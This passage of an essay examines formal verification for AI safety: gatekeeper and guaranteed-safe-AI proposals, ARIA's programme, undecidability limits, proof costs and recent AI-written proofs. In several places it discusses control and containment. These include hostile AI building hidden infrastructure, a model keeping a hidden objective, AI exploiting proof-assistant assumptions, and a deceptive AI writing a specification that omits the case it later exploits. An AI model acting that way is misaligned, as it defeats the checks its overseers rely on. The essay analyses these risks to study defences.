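A fixed distance is a problem because proofs have to allow for the worst case. When a computer adds n positive numbers, the standard bound on the relative error is about n times the largest relative error of a single rounding. For 4,096 numbers, this is about 0.02% in the 32-bit format but 200% in a common 16-bit one. Errors can also grow from layer to layer. If each of 60 layers could at worst double the error, the bound would grow by a factor of about 10¹⁸. Actual errors are far smaller because most cancel out, but a worst-case proof cannot rely on that.

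Donaldson's outline of Keystone doesn't settle how the proof will treat rounding, and the choice affects what the theorem guarantees. For example, if the order of operations is allowed to depend on other requests, isolation no longer follows from exact serving and needs its own proof. Still, engineers can choose between several precise statements about rounding, while they have no precise statement of harm to people.

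### Proposals to prove an AI safe

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed provably safe systems, which would extend proofs to machines that act on the physical world. Omohundro explains that a gatekeeper would stand between a large model and the world, and that the proposal doesn't involve proving anything about the model's weights. The model could run any computation, but it would have to submit each plan with a proof that the plan meets a specification. The gatekeeper would check the proof and block the plan if the proof failed.

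In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues described a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces or checks a proof that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification.

The guarantee has the same form as Russell and colleagues' general theorem, in which assumptions φ about the environment imply requirements ψ. But φ now describes part of the world, not just a computer.

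Since few useful actions are free of risk, the specification can limit a probability. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), suggests a limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. If M is the world model and ε a small number, the requirement could be

P_M(harm if the AI acts) − P_M(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε.

A proof can cover an AI whose reasoning nobody understands. Suppose an AI controls the water flowing into a tank that overflows above 10 metres, and a small program limits its choices. If the level is 7 metres or lower, the AI may add up to 2 metres in one step. If the level is higher, it may add nothing. Suppose also that the level starts at or below 9 metres. From 7 metres or lower it can rise to 9 at most, and from anything higher it can't rise at all, so it never passes 9. "The level is at most 9" is an invariant, like the loop invariant in binary search. The proof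 doesn't depend on how the AI makes its choices. It assumes no water gets in any other way, so it fails if the tank is open and it rains.

Dalrymple wrote in 2023 that people will eventually be able to build models that "comprehensively capture the physical phenomena and social affordances that underpin human flourishing". He conceded that it may be impossible to verify a fully general AI, but expected that people could still use one to write specifications for ambitious tasks and then find solutions that they can certify.

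### What happened to ARIA's programme

ARIA set out to develop these ideas in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Some teams would design languages and tools for world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organisation would get £18 million to develop AI systems that could use them. Other teams would apply the resulting gatekeeper in areas such as power grids and clinical trials. According to Ammann, the programme was also meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

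In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million strand. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he wanted to fund would probably arrive anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would reject every applicant. In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the money to tools and adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity.

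By late 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page had announced eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The same cybersecurity call funds Keystone. ARIA was inviting more teams to apply for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Each team must state which attacks its proofs cover and what those proofs assume, and ARIA assigns a separate red team to attack the result.

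The change of direction is only weak evidence against guaranteed safe AI. ARIA attributes it to the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, not to a failed attempt to model a power grid. ARIA continues to fund the mathematics and lists 22 theory projects, and Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices later. But the programme has postponed the demonstration that would have answered its critics, and it has little more than a year left.

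### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argued on the forum LessWrong in 2024 that nobody can model physical and social effects well enough to support strong guarantees about AI. He wrote that physics, chemistry and biology "do not have anything like complete symbolic rule sets".

Omohundro replied that physicists do have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience: the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity. Another reader doubted that this helps, since nobody could use those laws to predict how water freezes under pressure without having seen any experiments. A third defended Omohundro's claim about physics, but thought that today's supercomputers are far from able to simulate even a single oxygen nucleus from the laws for quarks, since it has 16 protons and neutrons and the limit seems to be about two.

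Complete laws of physics are not enough, because a verifier needs a model it can compute with. Omohundro's argument from engineering is better. Chip designers follow rules that keep a circuit within conditions they understand, so they don't need to solve the equations for every atom. This works because the designers control the circuit and can leave a safety margin. The argument gives much less reason to expect a usable model of an AI that negotiates contracts or advises a government, because nobody designs the people it affects. Omohundro also wants social institutions that manipulation cannot defeat, but the laws of physics don't include a definition of manipulation.

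The problem also arises when only software is involved. One commenter, who likes the idea of programs that come with proofs, asked how to specify that a program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The program might trigger one through a series of requests that each look harmless. A proof would need a description of every system the program could reach, including any undiscovered bugs.

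Omohundro told another reader that he aims to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. This avoids much of the difficulty, because engineers can prove that a database server is secure instead of proving that no program in the world will damage it. The reader called this a partial solution, since a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in secret. Omohundro agreed that a hidden AI could be a huge problem.

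Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for property-based testing. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one method among many. He objects that the guaranteed safe AI framework only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

Moving the problem can still be useful, because people can check a world model written for them to read instead of billions of weights. Ammann accepts that people must then place most of their trust in the specifications and assumptions, and much of her programme concerns tools to help inspect them. She also proposes monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens, and models that allow for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

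Suppose an AI proposes a plan that causes a blackout only if two power lines fail on the same day, and the probability of a blackout must stay below 10 in a million. Each line fails on at most 0.3% of days. If the failures are independent, both lines fail with a probability of at most 9 in a million, and the verifier accepts the plan. But if the lines share a pylon, one storm could bring down both, and the probability could be as high as 3,000 in a million. With a cautious model that doesn't assume independence, the verifier would reject the plan.

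Caution protects people from the things a modeller knows to be uncertain, but it also makes the gatekeeper reject more good plans. Caution doesn't help if the model leaves out a danger entirely, such as a cyberattack on both lines. Monitoring may catch the omission, but perhaps only after the damage has started. So Ammann's reply is convincing for a grid with a long record of failures, but much less convincing for an AI that does things nobody has done before.

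One of Hatfield-Dodds's examples is the DNA synthesis machine, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. He understood Tegmark and Omohundro to want a proof that each DNA sequence is safe for humans, and said this would take a thousand years of progress in biology. Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had never proposed this. In their proposal, a biosafety board would compile a list of safe sequences, and the machine would provably refuse to make any others.

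This reply replaces "does not harm people" with the precise property "permits only listed actions", and leaves the biology to the board. That could be a good arrangement, since the board can be slow and careful and an AI could not argue with the machine. But researchers who need a new sequence would have to wait for the board, and the proof would not improve the board's judgement.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects to the idea of building proved software tools instead of generally capable AI. He expects machine learning to outperform such tools at many tasks. He adds that a simple loop can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the next action and carrying out the answer. Omohundro agrees that the conversion is trivial and sees it as a reason to secure infrastructure. He concedes that this is easier if dangerous AI needs enormous data centres, which governments can regulate, than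 if it runs on phones.

### What undecidability rules out

A broader objection is that Rice's theorem makes it impossible to prove software correct. According to the theorem, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever opens a certain safe. If such a procedure existed, we could take any program q and write a new program that runs q, with q's own access to the safe blocked, and then opens the safe. The new program would open the safe exactly when q finishes, so the procedure would also determine whether q finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

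Pérez-Acle applies this to a gatekeeper that reads a program and has no time limit, but needs finite, checkable evidence for each verdict. He considers three rules.

| Rule | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

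A record of the program opening the safe is enough to prove a violation, and two reports that differ in one place are enough to prove that the secret leaked. But if one report stops and the other continues, the run whose report stopped may have ended or may just be slow, and no finite record can show which.

He also shows that a longer rulebook doesn't solve the problem. His example is a program that searches for evidence that would lead the gatekeeper to approve that same program, and opens the safe if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so the gatekeeper would approve an unsafe program. If the gatekeeper never approves unsafe programs, the evidence doesn't exist, so the program searches forever and the safe stays shut. The program is therefore safe, but the gatekeeper can never approve it. For any rulebook of n bits, there is such a program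 only slightly longer than n bits.

A time limit makes every rule decidable, since a checker can run the program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs. His simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that these hard cases rarely arise by chance and are mostly written deliberately.

These results show that no gatekeeper can approve every safe program and reject every unsafe one. A programmer can still write a particular program so that its safety is easy to prove. A program with no instruction that can reach the safe is one example, and binary search and seL4 are more useful ones. When people cite undecidability against him, Omohundro replies that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software if they design their own software for verification.

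A gatekeeper can refuse any program submitted without a proof. Compilers similarly reject some correct programs because their types don't match, and programmers then rewrite them. Pérez-Acle himself says that gatekeeping isn't hopeless, and describes a more modest task in which some programs must be approved, some must not, and the gatekeeper may approve or refuse the rest. If an AI submits the self-referring program, the gatekeeper refuses it, which does no harm unless somebody needed that program.

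Hasan (2026) claims a different limit in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a text x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, so a random text has higher complexity than a repetitive one of the same length. Let x record one input to an AI, its output and the policy it should follow, and let P(x) mean that the output follows the policy. Hasan proves that a fixed, sound proof system cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" once n is large enough. He concludes that no such system can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity.

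The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Mathematicians have known since 1974 that such a system cannot prove "K(x) > n" for large n, so it cannot prove that statement combined with P(x) either. P(x) alone may be easy to prove. If the policy is that a car's speed stays below 50 kilometres an hour, a checker can compare the recorded speed with 50, however random the rest of the record is.

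Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output instead of relying on a universal verifier. This is sensible and similar to Omohundro's gatekeeper, but it would not work if P(x) had no proof in the system.

### If the stronger proposals fail

Dickson's objection, and Hatfield-Dodds's about world models, apply when φ has to describe people, economies or living cells. A proof about serving code needs φ to describe only a processor, its memory and a few programming languages. Those descriptions can also be wrong, as the Rowhammer attack showed, but engineers can test and correct them. Undecidability applies equally to both projects, but it doesn't prevent either from proving a program correct if it was designed for proof. Even if nobody ever builds an adequate model of society, there is little reason to leave the serving software or the sandbox unproved.

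Some supporters of the stronger proposals already work on ordinary code. In 2026, Tegmark's foundation presented projects to prove correct parts of the encryption software behind the messaging app Signal. In late 2025, Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a firewall, proved correct, for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Hatfield-Dodds is broadly in favour of using AI to write software that is proved correct, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

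If the stronger proposals fail, however, proofs about the surrounding code will help less than their supporters might hope. A proof that the serving code runs the model exactly guarantees that users get the model the developer trained, including any hidden objective it has. A proved sandbox limits damage only as well as its list of permitted actions does, and a longer list makes the AI both more useful and more dangerous. Someone who thinks the main danger comes from what the model learned in training should therefore expect these proofs to help mostly with containment.

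Some training code has clean specifications too, including the code that caused the errors in GPT-2's and BLOOM's training. A gradient, which determines how training adjusts each weight, is a well-defined mathematical function of the loss, though rounding causes the same difficulty here as it does for exact serving. But nobody has formally defined the "low-quality" text that a data filter should remove or the "helpful" answers that a reward should favour.

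## Whether proofs cost too much, and what AI-written proofs change

Even when people can write a precise specification, proving that code meets it has usually cost more than they were willing to pay. The best-known cost figures come from the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler, both of which have been proved correct.

### What proofs cost before AI could write them

seL4 has 8,700 lines of C. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, according to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for every line of the program. CompCert has a better ratio. Donaldson divides its 42,000 lines of Rocq into about 6,000 for the compiler, 4,000 for definitions of the languages it handles and 32,000 for the proof, so each line of the compiler needed a little more than five lines of proof.

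Suppose an AI developer's training, grading and serving code comes to a million lines. At seL4's rate, proving all of it correct would take about 2,300 person-years. Kleppmann's "wild guess" is that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. If there are 300, they would need nearly eight years, working on nothing else.

The estimate of 2,300 person-years could be far too low. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large projects which suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. A million-line program is 115 times as long as seL4. If its statement were also 115 times as long, its proof would be about 13,000 times as long, or 2.6 billion lines. Engineers could avoid this by dividing the program into 115 parts and proving each one separately, which would keep the total to 23 million lines. But this works only if the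 boundaries between the parts are simple, and members of the seL4 project wrote that such interfaces are "rarely small or stable".

The estimate could also be too high. *lf-lean*, a 2026 report by Theorem, a company that works on AI for software verification, surveys large projects from 2008 to 2022. The median project proved 2,558 lines of code per person-year, almost six times seL4's rate. At that rate, a million lines would take about 390 person-years. This figure is rough too, because the projects proved different things with different tools.

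Nobody has to prove all million lines. Cost is a strong objection to proving everything a developer runs, but a weak one to proving only the part that confines the model. If a person-year costs $200,000, seL4's proof cost about $4 million, or $460 a line. At that price, proving a 10,000-line sandbox core would cost $4.6 million, which a large AI developer could have afforded even before AI could write proofs.

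Kleppmann argues that bugs in most software are expected to cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. He adds that users bear much of the cost of bugs, which gives developers less reason to pay for proofs.

### When the program keeps changing

A proof covers one version of a program. In a 1979 critique that Donaldson quotes, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis wrote that the abrupt way programs change "sounds the death knell for verification". They could imagine an enthusiast spending two or three years verifying a program that never changed, but people have to keep fixing and extending real programs. They saw no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original.

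seL4 provides a test of this. When its developers added one feature, called reply capabilities, updating the proofs took around a person-year. That is a twentieth of the original effort, so DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were too pessimistic about starting again from scratch. But a company that added 20 such features a year would need 20 person-years of proof work annually just to keep up.

Unrelated changes can also break proofs, as Amazon found with its authorization engine. This happens because a condition such as "for every position i, A[i] is at most A[i+1]" stands for an unlimited number of separate facts, and Dafny's automated prover uses patterns in the formulas to select which ones to try. Renaming a variable or reordering two assertions can change the selection, so a proof that used to work fails or runs out of time. The engineer gets little indication of what to fix. Amazon has published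 advice on structuring Dafny code to make this less likely.

### Why nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof

An AI model can take over much of this labour without anyone having to trust it, because the proof checker rejects bad proofs. A model that makes things up wastes time and computing power, but it can try again.

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of producing a valid proof, 60 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one, and the checker will identify it. Sixty attempts at writing a program without a proof are much less useful, because somebody still has to find out which one is right.

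Other people can also repeat the check. After an Anthropic researcher announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician at MIT ran the Lean check on his own computer, according to Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*.

Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past a checker. That is reasonable for the checker itself, but the Fermat trick in Lean got in through an assumption, and an AI under pressure to produce proofs might find other tricks. Researchers therefore add their own checks. In Theorem's project, an AI translated definitions from one proof assistant to another and proved each translation faithful. If the original lists the properties of the real numbers without defining them, the AI could define them as an empty set while keeping the assumption that at least one real number exists. It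 could then use this contradiction to prove any translation faithful, so the grader has to reject such definitions.

### Small programs

In early reports, AI-written proofs needed a lot of human help. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an experienced user found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps on its own but still needed him as a "project manager".

In his MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, supervised by Tegmark, Yao (2026) measured how much success at vericoding depends on how people use a model. In vericoding, an AI receives a formal specification and writes both the program and its proof. Yao used 423 Lean tasks from an existing benchmark, including algorithms on very large numbers of the kind used in cryptography. When the benchmark first appeared, models solved 27% of all its Lean tasks.

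Yao first used the benchmark's original method. A model got five attempts without extended reasoning, and after each failure it saw its last attempt and Lean's error messages. He then let models reason before answering, keep the whole conversation and search Lean's mathematical library. Each search or submission counted toward a fixed limit on calls to the model.

| Share of 423 tasks solved | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
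|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, 5 attempts | 24.6% | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Reasoning and search, 10 calls | 60.3% | 36.6% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Reasoning and search, 50 calls | 95.0% | 57.0% | 38.1% | 24.6% |

GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of the same tasks with the original method, so a newer model added little without the new method. Allowing more calls helped most on the large-number tasks, where GPT-5.4 solved 20 of the 62 in the first 20 calls and 22 more in the next ten. Yao suspected that the model was using a poor strategy for too long, and tried having one agent direct several others to try different approaches. With the same 50 calls, his first version solved only 67.8% of all the tasks.

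The ten-call run with GPT-5.4 cost about $65, or 15 cents a task. The 50-call run used about twice as many tokens, which suggests about 30 cents a task. These figures assume that providers charge nothing for rereading the earlier conversation, so the real cost would be higher, though still tiny compared with $460 for one line of seL4. But the tasks are much easier than proving a kernel correct, and each came with a specification.

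### Half the specifications were wrong

CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 short programming problems described in English. For each problem, the AI writes a specification in Lean and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It then writes the program and proves that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, the best methods completed one of the 161 problems. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tried three newer agents in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, and the best completed 59.

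Most of the remaining failures had little to do with writing proofs. In its first run, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a specification for every problem and tried to prove it equivalent to the reference, with these results:

| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| Proved the two equivalent | 59 |
| Reported an error in the reference | 66 |
| Reported that both were defensible readings of the English | 22 |
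| Reported an error in its own specification | 9 |
| Reported errors in both | 1 |
| Ran out of time | 4 |

Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references over all their runs. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. The best agent succeeded up to 96.2% of the time on problems where the references and everything else were sound.

This is a poor record for functions that are only a few lines long. The references tended to be too weak. Some did not specify what a function should do with inputs outside its normal range. This kind of error is hard to find by proof, because a weaker specification is easier to satisfy. A reference that contradicts its own examples is easier to catch, because the proof fails and the agent can look for a counterexample.

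The English descriptions were ambiguous even when nobody had made a mistake. The researchers asked Claude to write a specification for every reasonable reading of 105 descriptions. Only 15 of the 290 specifications it produced matched the reference. An AI can therefore prove that a program meets its reading of a request and still deliver something the person did not want.

### Using old code as the specification

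Theorem's *lf-lean* project avoids much of this difficulty by choosing a task where the old code serves as the specification. The company had AI models translate all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof, from Rocq to Lean. For each statement, the process went as follows:

1. A tool generated the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy.
2. The AI wrote a translation in Lean.
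3. Another tool converted the translation back into Rocq.
4. The AI proved that the result was equivalent to the original, and a grader checked the proof.

The models translated 1,237 statements without help. Six very hard ones blocked the other 33. A person solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years for the whole task, and claims that the models did the proofs more than 350 times faster.

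That speed-up is only a loose estimate. At the median rate of 2,558 lines a year, the proofs would have taken people roughly two years if one counts the original text's 6,000 or so lines, or ten if one counts the translation's 25,000 or so. The 15 hours also leave out the work of building the tools.

The method may save even more work on specifications. A person has to check only once that the tool's definition of "the new version does what the old version did" is correct, and can then use it for any number of translations. The same idea suits optimisation and refactoring, including the refactor that reversed the reward in GPT-2's training. It doesn't help with the first version of a program, or with the part of a change meant to alter the program's behaviour.

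The project also shows why it matters to divide proofs into parts. Many of the textbook's statements build on earlier ones, and the models never succeeded when they attempted more than nine such dependencies at once. The models did well when Theorem gave them the dependencies already translated and proved. Even then, most statements that needed 17 or more new lines were hard.

### Proofs about libraries in wide use

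In a larger project in 2026, Anthropic and Theorem applied AI-written proofs to 123 open-source libraries. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, describes the method. Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points, the functions other programs call to use the libraries, would not fail under stated conditions. Rocq checked the proofs.

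The proofs cover the machine code that the compiler produced for RISC-V, a type of processor, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them.

The project exposed hundreds of hidden errors. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers spend most of their time on much smaller inputs, while a proof about every permitted input must also cover large ones. Another error let a counter fall below its minimum during decompression, which could make the program write outside its allotted memory. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, and a logic error that let a program bypass a restriction on loading files. Claude repaired errors and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

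Anthropic stresses that the libraries are not free of bugs. Each guarantee covers only the properties and inputs in its proof, and holds only under the proof's assumptions. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs with all their library code built in, running on a model of Linux. Most computers use a different processor from the one assumed in the proofs, so they run different machine code that the proofs do not cover.

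"Does not fail" is also a weak requirement. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would meet it. The 239 successes don't give a success rate without the number of entry points that Claude tried and failed to prove. Still, when proofs cost as much as seL4's did, it would have been hard to imagine proofs about 123 libraries that weren't designed for proof.

Mathematics gives a better idea of how much proof AI can now write. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, more than half of the 23 million that a million-line program would need at seL4's ratio. But a large program has a long specification and changes every week, unlike the theorem's fixed, one-line statement. Even on the theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing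 Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents in early attempts lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

### Will proofs become ordinary practice?

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He expects proofs to become vastly cheaper just as people need them more, because a proof would let them use AI-written code without reading it. He suspects the main obstacle will then be culture rather than technology. The *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz reports that several startups, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, are developing AI to verify software.

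Donaldson is also hopeful, and more specific about where he expects AI to help. He divides the old difficulties into four problems of scale.

| Problem | The difficulty before AI | What Donaldson expects from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | People had to write long and very detailed arguments | A large change, since models propose proofs and checkers reject the bad ones |
| Algorithms | Automatic tools had too many states to explore | Little fundamental change, though agents can repair proofs that break |
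| Tools | Research tools could not handle the oddities of real code | Much cheaper prototypes, with less certainty about lasting tools |
| Teams | Few people had the skills, and dividing the work was hard | Useful work from beginners, and proofs that keep up with the code |

His own experience supports the first and last rows. He had never used Lean before he proved a sizeable result in it with AI help, and he considers the best models of late 2025 a sudden, large improvement. He also expects fewer people to develop deep expertise, because people who ask a model whenever they get stuck work faster but learn less. That could make it harder to find an expert to review a specification.

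Donaldson argues that the 1979 objection is much weaker if models can repair proofs reliably. This seems right for edits that don't change the specification, such as the ones that broke Amazon's proofs, because an agent can keep adjusting the proof until the prover accepts it. But when an edit changes what the program should do, someone has to change the specification first, and the prover can't check whether they changed it correctly.

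### Graphics processors and computing costs

For AI developers, the biggest gap is probably code for graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training and serving models. Such code may run thousands of threads, but the libraries in Anthropic and Theorem's project ran only one. Donaldson points out that a capable model can't reduce the number of states that an automatic checker has to explore.

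A written proof, however, doesn't need to check the states one at a time. The loop invariant for binary search covers every possible list with one argument, and a good invariant for a multithreaded program can likewise cover every order of steps. Donaldson suspects that models do well at proofs because writing one is more like programming than like an exhaustive search. Work on textbook algorithms provides some evidence. In RiSE MSR's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026), agents used Pulse, a language whose logic can handle concurrent programs. Keystone should show whether this extends to software as complicated as a model server.

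Computing costs seem less serious. In the *lf-lean* project, models wrote about 8.5 million lines, most of which did not end up in the final translation. If a line averages ten tokens, and a million tokens cost about $6 as in Yao's ten-call run, the writing cost around $500. Reasoning and rereading might multiply that by a hundred, to about $50,000, which is still well below the cost of one person-year. But weaker models did much worse in Yao's experiments, and Donaldson warns that only people with access to the best models will benefit.

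### Who will read the specifications?

Once AI writes the proofs, most of the remaining human work is deciding what to prove. Researchers at RiSE MSR call the scale at which agents can now produce proved code "jaw dropping", and name auditing specifications as the most prominent remaining challenge. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* found that a full cryptographic protocol can leave a person with a thousand lines of Lean statements to check, though this was still much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand. Claude helped by setting each Lean statement beside the English theorem from the paper, but many programs have no such paper.

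An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much a good specification helps in finding bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs in four widely used programs. Claude Mythos 5 tried to find each bug by writing an informal correctness proof, one that no proof checker verifies. The model found eight of the bugs when it had to work out for itself which rule the code should obey, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule.

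The second result makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers already knew which rule each bug broke and so told the model roughly where to look. In ordinary work, someone would have to write many rules, and the code would obey most of them. The same experiment suggests that a specification matters less if a capable model simply reviews the code. Mythos 5 found 11 bugs this way without the rules and 20 with them.

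How much people have to read depends on how long the specifications are. Suppose AI systems write a million lines of code a month and a person can check 50 lines of specification an hour. Cedar's model is about a tenth as long as its production code. At that ratio, people would have to read 100,000 lines a month, which is full-time work for about 12 people. ShardStore's reference models are about a hundredth as long as the program, and at that ratio one or two people could keep up. A company could save a lot of work by specifying only the properties that matter most, but this would leave more of the program's behaviour unspecified.

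Kleppmann suggests that AI could help to write specifications by translating between formal and ordinary language, and considers the risk of losing something in translation manageable. The results on CLEVER make that look optimistic. The risk is greater if the AI might be deceptive, because it could deliberately write a specification that looks complete but leaves out the one case it would later exploit, and a proof checker would still accept a proof that the code meets that specification.

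Competition makes careful review less likely. A company that delays a release to study its specifications loses customers to a faster rival, while its users, and perhaps people who never used the product, bear much of the harm from an error it misses. AI-written proofs reduce this pressure because they take the company little time. But people still need just as long to read the specifications. A company in a hurry could have the AI write those too, and then release software proved to meet a specification that nobody there has read.
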